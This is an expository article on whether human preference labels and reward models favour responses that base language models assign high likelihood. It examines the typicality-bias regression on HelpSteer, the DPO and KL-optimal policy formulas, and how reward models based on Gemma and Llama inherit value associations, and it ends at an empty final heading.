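# How base-model likelihood leaks into learned preferences over AI responses

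## What does it mean for a reward model to learn probability instead of quality?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of AI chatbots train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), improves the chatbot's responses only to the extent that the scores track quality.

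A reward model's score may track a response's probability as well as its quality. Most reward models start out as language models, which are trained to predict text and assign a probability to every possible response. If the more probable of two equally good responses reliably scores higher, the score partly reflects probability.

### How probable is a response?

A language model handles text as tokens, units about the size of a word or a piece of one ("learn" and "-ing", say). Given all the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

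$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_j$ its $j$-th token and $m$ the number of tokens. The first stage of training adjusts the model to make this product high for text from a huge collection of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Meta's Llama 3. A model that has had only this stage, with no training on instructions or preferences, is a base model.

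The product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood of the response. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-likelihood, and perplexity is the exponential of minus that average. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices for each token. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token in the response a probability of 1, and it equals the vocabulary size if the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

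These measures can disagree about which of two answers is more likely. For example, readers might find a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer to the same question equally good. In the simplest case, the base model gives every token a probability of one quarter, which is a log-probability of −1.39. In a more realistic case, the first 20 tokens of either answer are harder to predict, with log-probabilities of −2.0 each, and later tokens are easier, at −1.2 each.

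| | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at −1.39: total log-likelihood | −27.7 | −277.3 |
| Every token at −1.39: per-token log-likelihood | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Every token at −1.39: perplexity | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harder opening: total log-likelihood | −40 | −256 |
| Harder opening: per-token log-likelihood | −2.00 | −1.28 |
| Harder opening: perplexity | 7.4 | 3.6 |

The long answer's total is far lower in both cases, just because it has more tokens. The per-token averages are equal in the first case, and the long answer's is higher in the second. So averaging removes the large penalty on length but can leave a smaller bias toward long answers.

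The start of a text does tend to be harder to predict, though the pattern is messy. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) traces it to work by Claude Shannon in 1951, and corrects for it by comparing each sentence only with others of the same length. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that the perplexity of well-written Wikipedia sentences varies widely below about 25 tokens and falls as the text gets longer. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that in model-written answers to reasoning problems, the average log-probability rises by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. But the first tokens of those answers were easy to predict, because so many of them open with stock phrases like "To solve this problem". A single average hides these differences, which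 is why *MesaNet* (2025), a paper on model architecture, compares models' likelihoods at each token position separately.

### How comparisons become a score

To build a reward model, a developer takes an existing language model (the starting model), either base or instruction-tuned, and replaces the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert explains that training labels usually come from raters who compare two responses, often on a graded scale (the scale for the early Claude models had eight points and no option for a tie), and that developers then reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response.

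The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects scores to choices. Suppose a rater perceives the score of each response plus a random error, and picks whichever sum is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, then the probability of choosing response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ depends only on the lead in score, $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$:

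$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The log-odds that a response wins a comparison equal its lead in score, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning and a two-point lead means 88%. Training minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-d})$ over the labelled pairs, where $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

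This loss contains scores and labels but no separate term for quality. Any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss. Lambert lists what ends up in the single score, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

An AI judge, by contrast, is a language model prompted to give a verdict, with no trained score output. The prompt in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) is typical. It contains two assistants' responses, criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and instructions to put two scores from 1 to 10 on the first line, explain them afterwards, and not let the order of the responses affect the result. The judge generates the scores as ordinary predicted tokens. The network that produces the verdict could also be used to compute how probable each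 response is, so it is at least plausible that this probability affects the verdict.

### What the score does to the chatbot

In reinforcement learning the model under training is called the policy. Maximising reward alone would let it wander into strange text that happens to score well, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage:

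$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it.

The best possible policy has an exact formula, and Truong, in *Human Preference Models*, derives it in a few lines. Write out the KL term and divide everything by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Move $r/\beta$ inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide that product by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, to make it a proper distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when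 its two distributions coincide, so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives answer A three times the probability of answer B, but B's reward is one point higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the reward multiplies B's odds relative to A by $e^2\approx7.4$, making B about two and a half times as probable as A. With $\beta=2$, the factor is only 1.65, and A remains more probable. Reference probability therefore influences the trained chatbot by design, even when the reward measures only quality, and a reward that also included a likelihood term would count that probability twice.

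Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in a comparison. So DPO puts the remaining term, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities times $\beta$, into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the labelled pairs directly, with no separate reward model. The log-ratio is called the implicit reward. A response earns nothing here for being probable; it has to be more probable under the trained model than under the reference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extend the idea to any two language models, reading the gap between their log-probabilities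 as the reward that would turn one into the other. (Their $\beta$ multiplies the reward in the exponent, so it is the inverse of the one used here.)

### The likelihood effect

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame human raters' taste for familiar text for the sameness of chatbot output, such as the same coffee joke five times running. Their model of the reward can serve for any scorer, human or machine:

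$$\text{score}=\text{quality}+\alpha\times\text{log-likelihood}+\text{noise}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the likelihood effect, which is how much the score changes with a response's log-likelihood when its quality is held fixed. More predictable responses score higher if $\alpha$ is positive and lower if it is negative, while at zero predictability has no effect. Under Bradley–Terry, $\alpha$ times the gap in log-likelihood between two responses is added to the log-odds that the first is preferred. For example, if two equally good responses have per-token log-likelihoods of −1.2 and −1.7, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, close to what Zhang and colleagues estimate for human ratings, the gap of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the log-odds and the more predictable response wins 57% of the time. That edge is modest in one comparison, but training on the score can amplify it by concentrating the policy on responses that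 are already likely under the reference model.

The value of $\alpha$ means little unless we know whether it multiplies a total log-likelihood or a per-token average. In the table's second case the totals differ by 216, so an $\alpha$ of 0.6 on that scale would add an implausibly large 130 or so to the log-odds. *Verbalized Sampling* writes its equation with the total but estimates $\alpha$ from per-token averages, and the two coefficients are not interchangeable. The choice of model used to compute the likelihood also matters, because a base model, a reward model's starting model and an AI judge can each assign high likelihood to different text.

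### Four routes to a likelihood effect

Likelihood enters a reward model most directly through human taste. *Verbalized Sampling* draws on psychological findings that people come to like what they have met often (the mere-exposure effect), judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and examine material less critically when it fits what they already believe. If raters do the same when comparing responses, their labels contain a positive $\alpha$. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would reproduce it, and neither more labels of the same kind nor a better optimiser would remove it.

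A reward model can also inherit preferences from its base model, even if the raters were unbiased. Preference training adjusts a network that has already learned associations from predicting text, and some of those associations may survive. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues trace this difference to the log-probabilities of the underlying language models. The result shows that reward models can inherit particular values, but showing that they favor probable text in general would require separate evidence.

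The way developers assemble the pairs can also link likelihood to the label, even when no rater judges the responses. In one recipe that Lambert describes, the developer samples one response to "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase" and another to the same request without the lowercase instruction, then labels the first as the winner. The loser answers a different prompt, so it should usually be less probable given the prompt with the lowercase instruction, and higher likelihood predicts winning. SPIN, which Zeng and colleagues cover, should have the opposite effect. It pairs an expert's demonstration with a sample from the model under training and always labels the demonstration as better. Models tend to assign higher probability to their own samples than to human writing, so the less probable response wins.

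Finally, likelihood may only be a proxy for length or style. Per-token likelihood changes with length, as the table shows, and some styles are more predictable to a base model than others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persist, along with a previously unreported bias toward the styles of particular models. A scorer with either bias would show a non-zero $\alpha$ in any analysis that omitted length and style, and the coefficient would shrink once the analysis controlled for them.

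Theory gives limited support to the last two routes. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) treat DPO as a logistic regression on the differences between winning and losing responses, and split those differences into features that determine quality and features that do not. For a linearised version of the loss, they prove that an irrelevant feature generically gains weight if it is unevenly spread between winners and losers or correlates with quality. More data from the same source does not remove the weight.

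"Generically" leaves room for an important exception. With one quality feature and one likelihood feature, write $q$ and $\ell$ for the winner's lead over the loser in each. The solution of Moya and colleagues then gives likelihood a weight proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]$$

The likelihood effect is zero when the winning responses' average lead in likelihood is exactly what their lead in quality predicts, as it would be if raters judged on quality alone. A model that can measure quality fully therefore doesn't have to learn a likelihood effect, even if likelihood and quality are correlated. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so likelihood still helps them predict which response raters prefer.

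### Good text is often probable text

That correlation is the main reason $\alpha$ is hard to measure. A base model learns from human writing, so text it assigns high probability should look like something a competent person would write, and gibberish should get low probability. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews the long use of this assumption and where it fails: quality rises with probability up to a point near the typical information content of human text, then falls. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would therefore still give higher scores, on average, to more probable responses over much of the range.

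*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* shows the lower end of that range. It sampled 100 answers to each of 1,500 reasoning problems and classified an answer as right if its log-probability cleared a threshold. Accuracy climbed quickly as the threshold rose to −2.5, stayed flat up to −1.0, and then dropped because the stricter thresholds classified many correct answers as wrong. Very improbable answers were mostly wrong. The drop shows that many correct answers are only moderately probable, but not that the most probable answers are bad.

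The raw correlation between reward and likelihood can even change sign depending on whether it is computed over single responses or over averages of many. Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 responses from an RLHF-trained version of Llama 2 and compared each one's reward with its log-likelihood under the model before RLHF. Across single responses, the rank correlation was +0.38. When they resampled the responses into large collections and compared the averages, it was −0.93. The reversal follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, which makes $\log \pi^*$ equal to the reference log-likelihood plus $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Over a large sample from the trained model, the average of $\log \pi^*$ settles near a fixed value, so a collection with a higher average reward must have a lower average reference log-likelihood. Neither correlation estimates $\alpha$, because the first mixes likelihood with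 quality and the second would appear however reward and likelihood were related in single responses.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found a third pattern in comparisons across languages, where less probable text tended to score higher. It correlated the average reward in each language with the average total negative log-likelihood, for four reward models on four kinds of task. The mean rank correlation was 0.38, but individual results ranged from −0.66 to 0.86. The pattern may have little to do with predictability per token, because totals grow with the number of tokens and tokenizers split some languages into many more tokens than others.

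One way to try to separate probability from quality is to compare only responses of similar quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and compared them with perplexities from 56 language models, scores from six reward models and ratings from four AI judges. All three kinds of score agreed less with the average human ratings when the comparison was limited to responses of similar quality. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because narrowing the range of any variable weakens its correlations. Weak agreement with human ratings also doesn't show what the scores track instead.

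Estimating $\alpha$ requires responses that differ in likelihood but not in quality. Researchers can match responses on a separate quality rating, which is easy, but the rating may miss something readers value. Or they can rewrite a response to make it more or less predictable and check that nothing else changed, which is harder to do well. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which treats reward modelling as a causal problem, argues for more interventions like the second method, because reward models trained naively on observed preferences can fail when a hidden factor shapes both the text and the label, and targeted interventions are one way to break that link.

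## Do human ratings favour text that a base model finds likely?

Human raters tend to favour likelier text, by a modest margin. Zhang and colleagues found that when two responses were rated equally correct, the one with the higher per-token log-likelihood more often got the higher helpfulness rating. They attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text at equal quality. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and other researchers already cite the bias as established. For example, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) lists it among the causes of low diversity in chatbot output without testing it again.

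Showing that human ratings favour text a base model finds likely is not enough to show that the ratings are biased. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, tone and length, and clear writing may be both better and more likely under the base model.

### Why people might prefer predictable text

The oldest psychological finding behind the hypothesis is the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc reported in 1968. In his experiments, people gave warmer ratings to unfamiliar items, such as nonsense words, when they had seen them more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the appeal of easy text to processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information, citing Reber and colleagues (2004) and Alter and Oppenheimer (2009).

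Log-likelihood doesn't directly measure exposure or ease of reading. Zajonc's participants saw the same item repeatedly, whereas a rater usually reads a new response once. Mere exposure could therefore explain a preference for likely text only if familiar words and phrases made raters like a new response more. Fluency is a closer match to likelihood because predictable words are generally easier to read.

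A preference for easy text is sometimes a mistake, because smooth wording can make a false claim sound true. But raters are right to prefer an explanation that is easier to follow. Either reason for the preference would produce a positive $\alpha$. The psychology doesn't predict how large $\alpha$ should be for chatbot responses, so any estimate has to come from ratings of those responses.

### The HelpSteer regression

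The ratings come from a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *HelpSteer*. The Nvidia researchers sampled four responses to each prompt from one of the company's own models. About 200 annotators in the United States then scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response by itself instead of choosing between two.

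Zhang and colleagues built the comparisons afterwards. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and computed per-token log-likelihoods under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a single predictor:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(A\text{ rated more helpful})}{\Pr(B\text{ rated more helpful})}=\alpha\,(\bar\ell_A-\bar\ell_B)$$

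where $\bar\ell$ is the per-token log-likelihood of a response. They also fitted a version to 28,283 pairs with any correctness scores, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

| Pairs | Base model | $\alpha$ (standard error) | Odds ratio for a lead of one standard deviation | Win probability at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 59% |
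| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 60% |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 64% |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 65% |

Halving a response's perplexity adds 0.69 to its per-token log-likelihood. That multiplies the response's odds of winning by about 1.5 if $\alpha$ is 0.57 and by about 1.6 if $\alpha$ is 0.65. The standard errors are small enough to rule out chance.

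The odds ratios imply that one standard deviation is a gap of about 0.6 in the matched pairs. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points in win probability. That is the difference between a response one standard deviation less likely than its rival and a response one standard deviation more likely. For Llama, the win probability rises from 41% to 59% between those two points. Most gaps are smaller than one standard deviation. If they follow a normal curve, always choosing the likelier response would pick the winner in about 57% of the matched pairs. The Decoder's news report on the paper, *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, badly overstated this when it said that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer.

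Even the 57% probably covers only pairs with different helpfulness scores. At four responses per prompt, HelpSteer's 37,120 responses could form about 55,000 pairs, but the larger regression has only 28,283. Held-out test data would account for some of the missing pairs, but most were probably ties on helpfulness, which have no winner to predict. The effect would be smaller if ties were included.

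The larger regression has lower coefficients than the one for matched pairs, but its odds ratios are higher because the gaps in likelihood are about twice as spread out, with a standard deviation near 1.3. Responses that differ in correctness must therefore differ much more in likelihood than equally correct responses do. This doesn't show whether correct responses are more or less likely, but it makes it harder to treat likelihood as a matter of style alone.

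### The check on four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and used five smaller base models to count how often the preferred response was the more likely one. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
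| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | Humans | 54.2 | 56.4 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 60.2 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Humans | 56.2 | 59.8 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 61.7 |

The paper reports rates 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but two of the results for summaries are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the 1.6-point result is compatible with no preference. The paper also reports that larger base models generally show higher rates. This holds fairly well for summaries but not for Skywork, where one of the two smallest models has the highest rate.

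This check is much weaker evidence of human bias than the regression. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so that row measures an AI judge's preferences. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues did not match these pairs on quality, because most of the datasets have no separate score for correctness. If better responses tend to be likelier, a rater with no typicality bias would still pick the likelier response more than half the time, so 50% is the wrong baseline.

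Chen, Malladi and colleagues had already computed the same statistic in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), to test whether preference training teaches a language model to assign higher probability to preferred responses. They found that it mostly doesn't. On one validation set, four preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher per-token likelihood in 53% or 54% of pairs. With total log-likelihood, the figure fell to 40–42%. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their totals.

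The same labels can therefore suggest that raters prefer likely text or unlikely text, depending on whether the researcher divides by length. Chen and colleagues' models had been through preference training, so their numbers are not direct estimates for base models. But Chen and colleagues also found that a model's likelihoods before DPO training largely determine how it ranks the pairs afterwards. Zhang and colleagues specify per-token averages for the HelpSteer regression but don't say which measure they used for the four datasets. Rates this far above 50% would be surprising if they had used totals.

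### Bias, or a sign of quality?

The matched regression has no predictor except likelihood, so anything else that raters care about can end up in $\alpha$. To a first approximation,

$$\hat\alpha\approx\alpha+c\,g$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimate, $c$ is how much a one-point lead in some omitted quality adds to the log-odds of winning, and $g$ is the average lead in that quality that goes with a lead of one in per-token log-likelihood.

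Suppose the omitted quality is clarity, scored from 0 to 4, and each point adds 1 to the log-odds. The estimate of 0.57 could then arise with a true $\alpha$ of zero if, at a typical gap of 0.6, the likelier response were on average only about a third of a point clearer. Raters would have no bias towards likelier text and would be rewarding clear writing, which also happens to be likelier.

Wang and colleagues, who created HelpSteer, measured the coherence of their trained chatbots by perplexity under a base model, counting lower perplexity as more coherent. They chose Llama 2 13B as the base model partly because it could tell real documents from copies with the sentences shuffled, with 98.5% accuracy on Reddit posts and 99.7% on legal text. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same quantity to measure typicality.

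Length would lead to a different conclusion. Per-token likelihood can rise with length, as the first section showed, and raters often like longer answers, so controlling for length would shrink $\alpha$. If raters liked the extra length for its own sake, the labels would still contain a bias, but toward length rather than likelihood. If they liked the extra information that came with it, that part of the effect would reflect quality. Separating the two is difficult even in an experiment. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had responses rewritten to change which one was longer, but still couldn't isolate length bias because the rewriting may have altered the content too.

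Matching responses on correctness partly controls for completeness, because the HelpSteer guidelines count completeness as part of correctness. To score 4, a response must be accurate and leave out no necessary detail. But the matching is coarse. A score of 3 allows "a small amount of missing information", so two responses that score 3 can differ in completeness. If the one the base model finds more likely tends to be more complete, $\alpha$ is too high.

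Controlling for tone could make the estimate of $\alpha$ smaller or larger, because polite stock phrases are predictable, and some raters find them helpful while others find them tiresome. If $\alpha$ fell to zero, raters would still be favouring a particular style, and whether that is a bias would depend on whether users want it.

The HelpSteer ratings provide some evidence against the idea that coherence, at least as annotators scored it, accounts for the whole likelihood effect. Correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness and by itself explains about 72.7% of the variation in it. Adding the scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers all responses and not just the matched pairs, and because the likelihood effect also explains only a small part of the variation. A much better test would add those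 three scores and the token count to the matched regression. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test, but the dataset is public.

The matching could also hide some of the bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found indications that a text's style affects even ratings of specific errors. If raters give predictable text slightly too much credit for correctness, then in a pair with equal correctness scores, the likelier response is on average less correct. This would lower its helpfulness ratings, so the estimated $\alpha$ would be too low.

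Finally, high likelihood in HelpSteer may not always reflect familiar style. Many of the prompts supply a text and ask for a summary, a rewrite or an extract, and the average prompt is five times as long as the average response. The log-likelihood is conditional on the prompt, so a response that stays close to the supplied wording is highly probable even when that wording is unusual. Staying close can be good when the task is extraction, but it can make a summary worse. One example in the annotation guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary, and a response that merely copies the first sentence of the source scores 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness. Fitting $\alpha$ separately for tasks with and without a supplied text would show how much of the effect comes from responses staying close to that text.

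These points support a positive association between likelihood and rated helpfulness at equal correctness. An $\alpha$ of 0.57 is best read as an estimate of typicality bias plus whatever clarity, length and tone contribute, so the published regression doesn't show how large the bias itself is. Based on the attribute scores, I think some effect would remain under better controls.

### Very likely text and very unlikely text

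A single coefficient also hides how the effect of likelihood differs between odd text and highly predictable text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 passages with widely varying likelihoods under GPT-2, an early language model. Average ratings rose with total log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap.

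In their examples, a continuation of a sentence about a phone menu with a log-likelihood of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 read normally, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were likely enough to fall past the turning point, so for nearly everything the model would normally write, likelier text got better ratings. But much of that rise came from raters marking down nonsense, as good raters should. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which reviews later work, similarly notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, although being hard to predict is not itself a defect.

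Human writing is the clearest case of good text that isn't especially likely. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) found that the best text, whether human or machine-generated, usually doesn't have the highest probability. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reanalysed public human ratings of text from several sources. Human-written text scored highest, and text from beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, scored lowest. If those raters preferred predictable text, the preference was too weak to outweigh the dullness and repetition that beam search tends to produce.

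HelpSteer's responses mostly fall in the middle of the likelihood range, because they were all sampled from one model with the least probable tokens excluded at each step. The estimate of 0.57 may hold for that part of the range but be wrong for human writing or very predictable text.

A small experiment on fiction gives a rough check outside that range. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o in 60% of judgements at one setting and 63% at another, but preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 in 43%. An earlier version of the paper reports the stories' perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B. The newer model's stories were harder to predict in both families, with a perplexity of 16.3 for GPT-5 against 9.5 for GPT-4o,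 and 8.9 for DeepSeek-R1 against 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3.

Each of those differences is a gap of about 0.55 in per-token log-likelihood. If $\alpha$ were 0.57 and the stories were otherwise equally good, the less predictable story would win about 42% of the time in both families. The DeepSeek result is close to that, but the GPT result goes in the opposite direction. With so few readers, all three results are statistically compatible with no preference, and the models surely differ in more than predictability. The GPT result therefore doesn't refute typicality bias, but it suggests that other differences between stories can easily outweigh it. Sentence length may be one such difference, since the story with the shorter sentences tended to win, with a correlation of −0.59 between the difference in average sentence length and the readers' overall preference.

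## Do reward models inherit preferences from the language models they start from?

Reward models inherit preferences from their starting models, as the "Love" and "Freedom" example in the first section showed. They also tend to rank text from the model family they started from higher than other reward models do. Neither finding is enough to show a likelihood effect, because a reward model can inherit particular associations without inheriting a general preference for probable text.

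Separate terms can represent these two kinds of inheritance. For a reward model that starts from language model $M$, write

$$r_M(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\,\ell_M(x,y)+a_M(x,y)$$

where $q$ is quality, $\ell_M$ is the response's log-likelihood under $M$, and $a_M$ is everything else the reward model takes over from $M$, such as particular associations. Now take two reward models with identical training data, one starting from Gemma ($G$) and one from Llama ($L$), and subtract:

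$$r_G-r_L=\alpha\,(\ell_G-\ell_L)+(a_G-a_L)$$

Subtracting one model's reward from the other's cancels out the quality of the response, so researchers don't need to measure it. This assumes that both models score on the same scale and have the same $\alpha$. In practice, researchers usually compare ranks. Any systematic difference between the two rewards shows that something was inherited. Showing that the reward models favour probability itself would require the difference in reward to follow the difference in log-likelihood across all kinds of responses, including those unrelated to love or freedom.

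### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, the method behind the "Love" and "Freedom" result. The researcher picks a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the response. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code. The scores give a complete ranking of one-token answers, which length can't distort because all the answers are equally long.

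The 2025 paper applied this to ten open reward models that scored highly on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Four started from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3. On its own, a shared base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. But when Christian and colleagues added how close the two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and a shared base model only 0.05. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th.

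In a more specific test of the same ten reward models, the 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues compared how they ranked words about agency and words about communion. Agency concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). The words came from a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted them into these categories. The researchers used 54 prompts with small differences in wording, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. For each prompt, they took the median rank that each reward model gave to each kind of word.

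When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models, since their ten top-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

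The reversal matters because a model that simply favoured communion words would rank them higher whatever the question. With a second dictionary, of moral terms, the rankings did not always reverse. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both kinds of question, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both. That looks more like a general preference for certain vocabulary than a value, and a likelihood effect could produce such a preference.

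### The same split in the language models

The difference between the families existed before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies, and ranked them by the log-probability that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

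To compare the two models across their whole shared vocabulary, the researchers started from the gap in log-probability, which the first section described as an implicit reward. The raw gap exaggerates differences on rare tokens. If one model gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the gap is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. A word with a probability of 10% under one model and 50% under the other has a gap of only 1.6.

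Their solution, the mixture-weighted log-ratio, multiplies the gap by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{MWLR}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The scrap of code now scores about 0.000000003 and the word scores 0.48. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, using the same chat format as in the fine-tuning, all ten words were in the top ten.

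They then compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, meaning it leaned most strongly toward Llama. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

This measure picks up more than values. The token that leaned most strongly toward Gemma was a pair of asterisks, which opens bold text. The token with the second-strongest lean toward Llama was "That", which is more likely the start of a sentence than an answer to the question. Other tokens with high scores were fragments such as "Har" and "Lib", presumably the beginnings of "Harmony" and "Liberty", so a longer word's score may appear under its first fragment.

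For agency and communion words, the gap in reward and the gap in log-probability have the same direction. But Christian and colleagues don't report how closely the two gaps track each other across the rest of the vocabulary, which is needed to estimate $\alpha$. Their code, data and trained reward models are public, so someone else could regress one gap on the other.

### How much does preference training remove?

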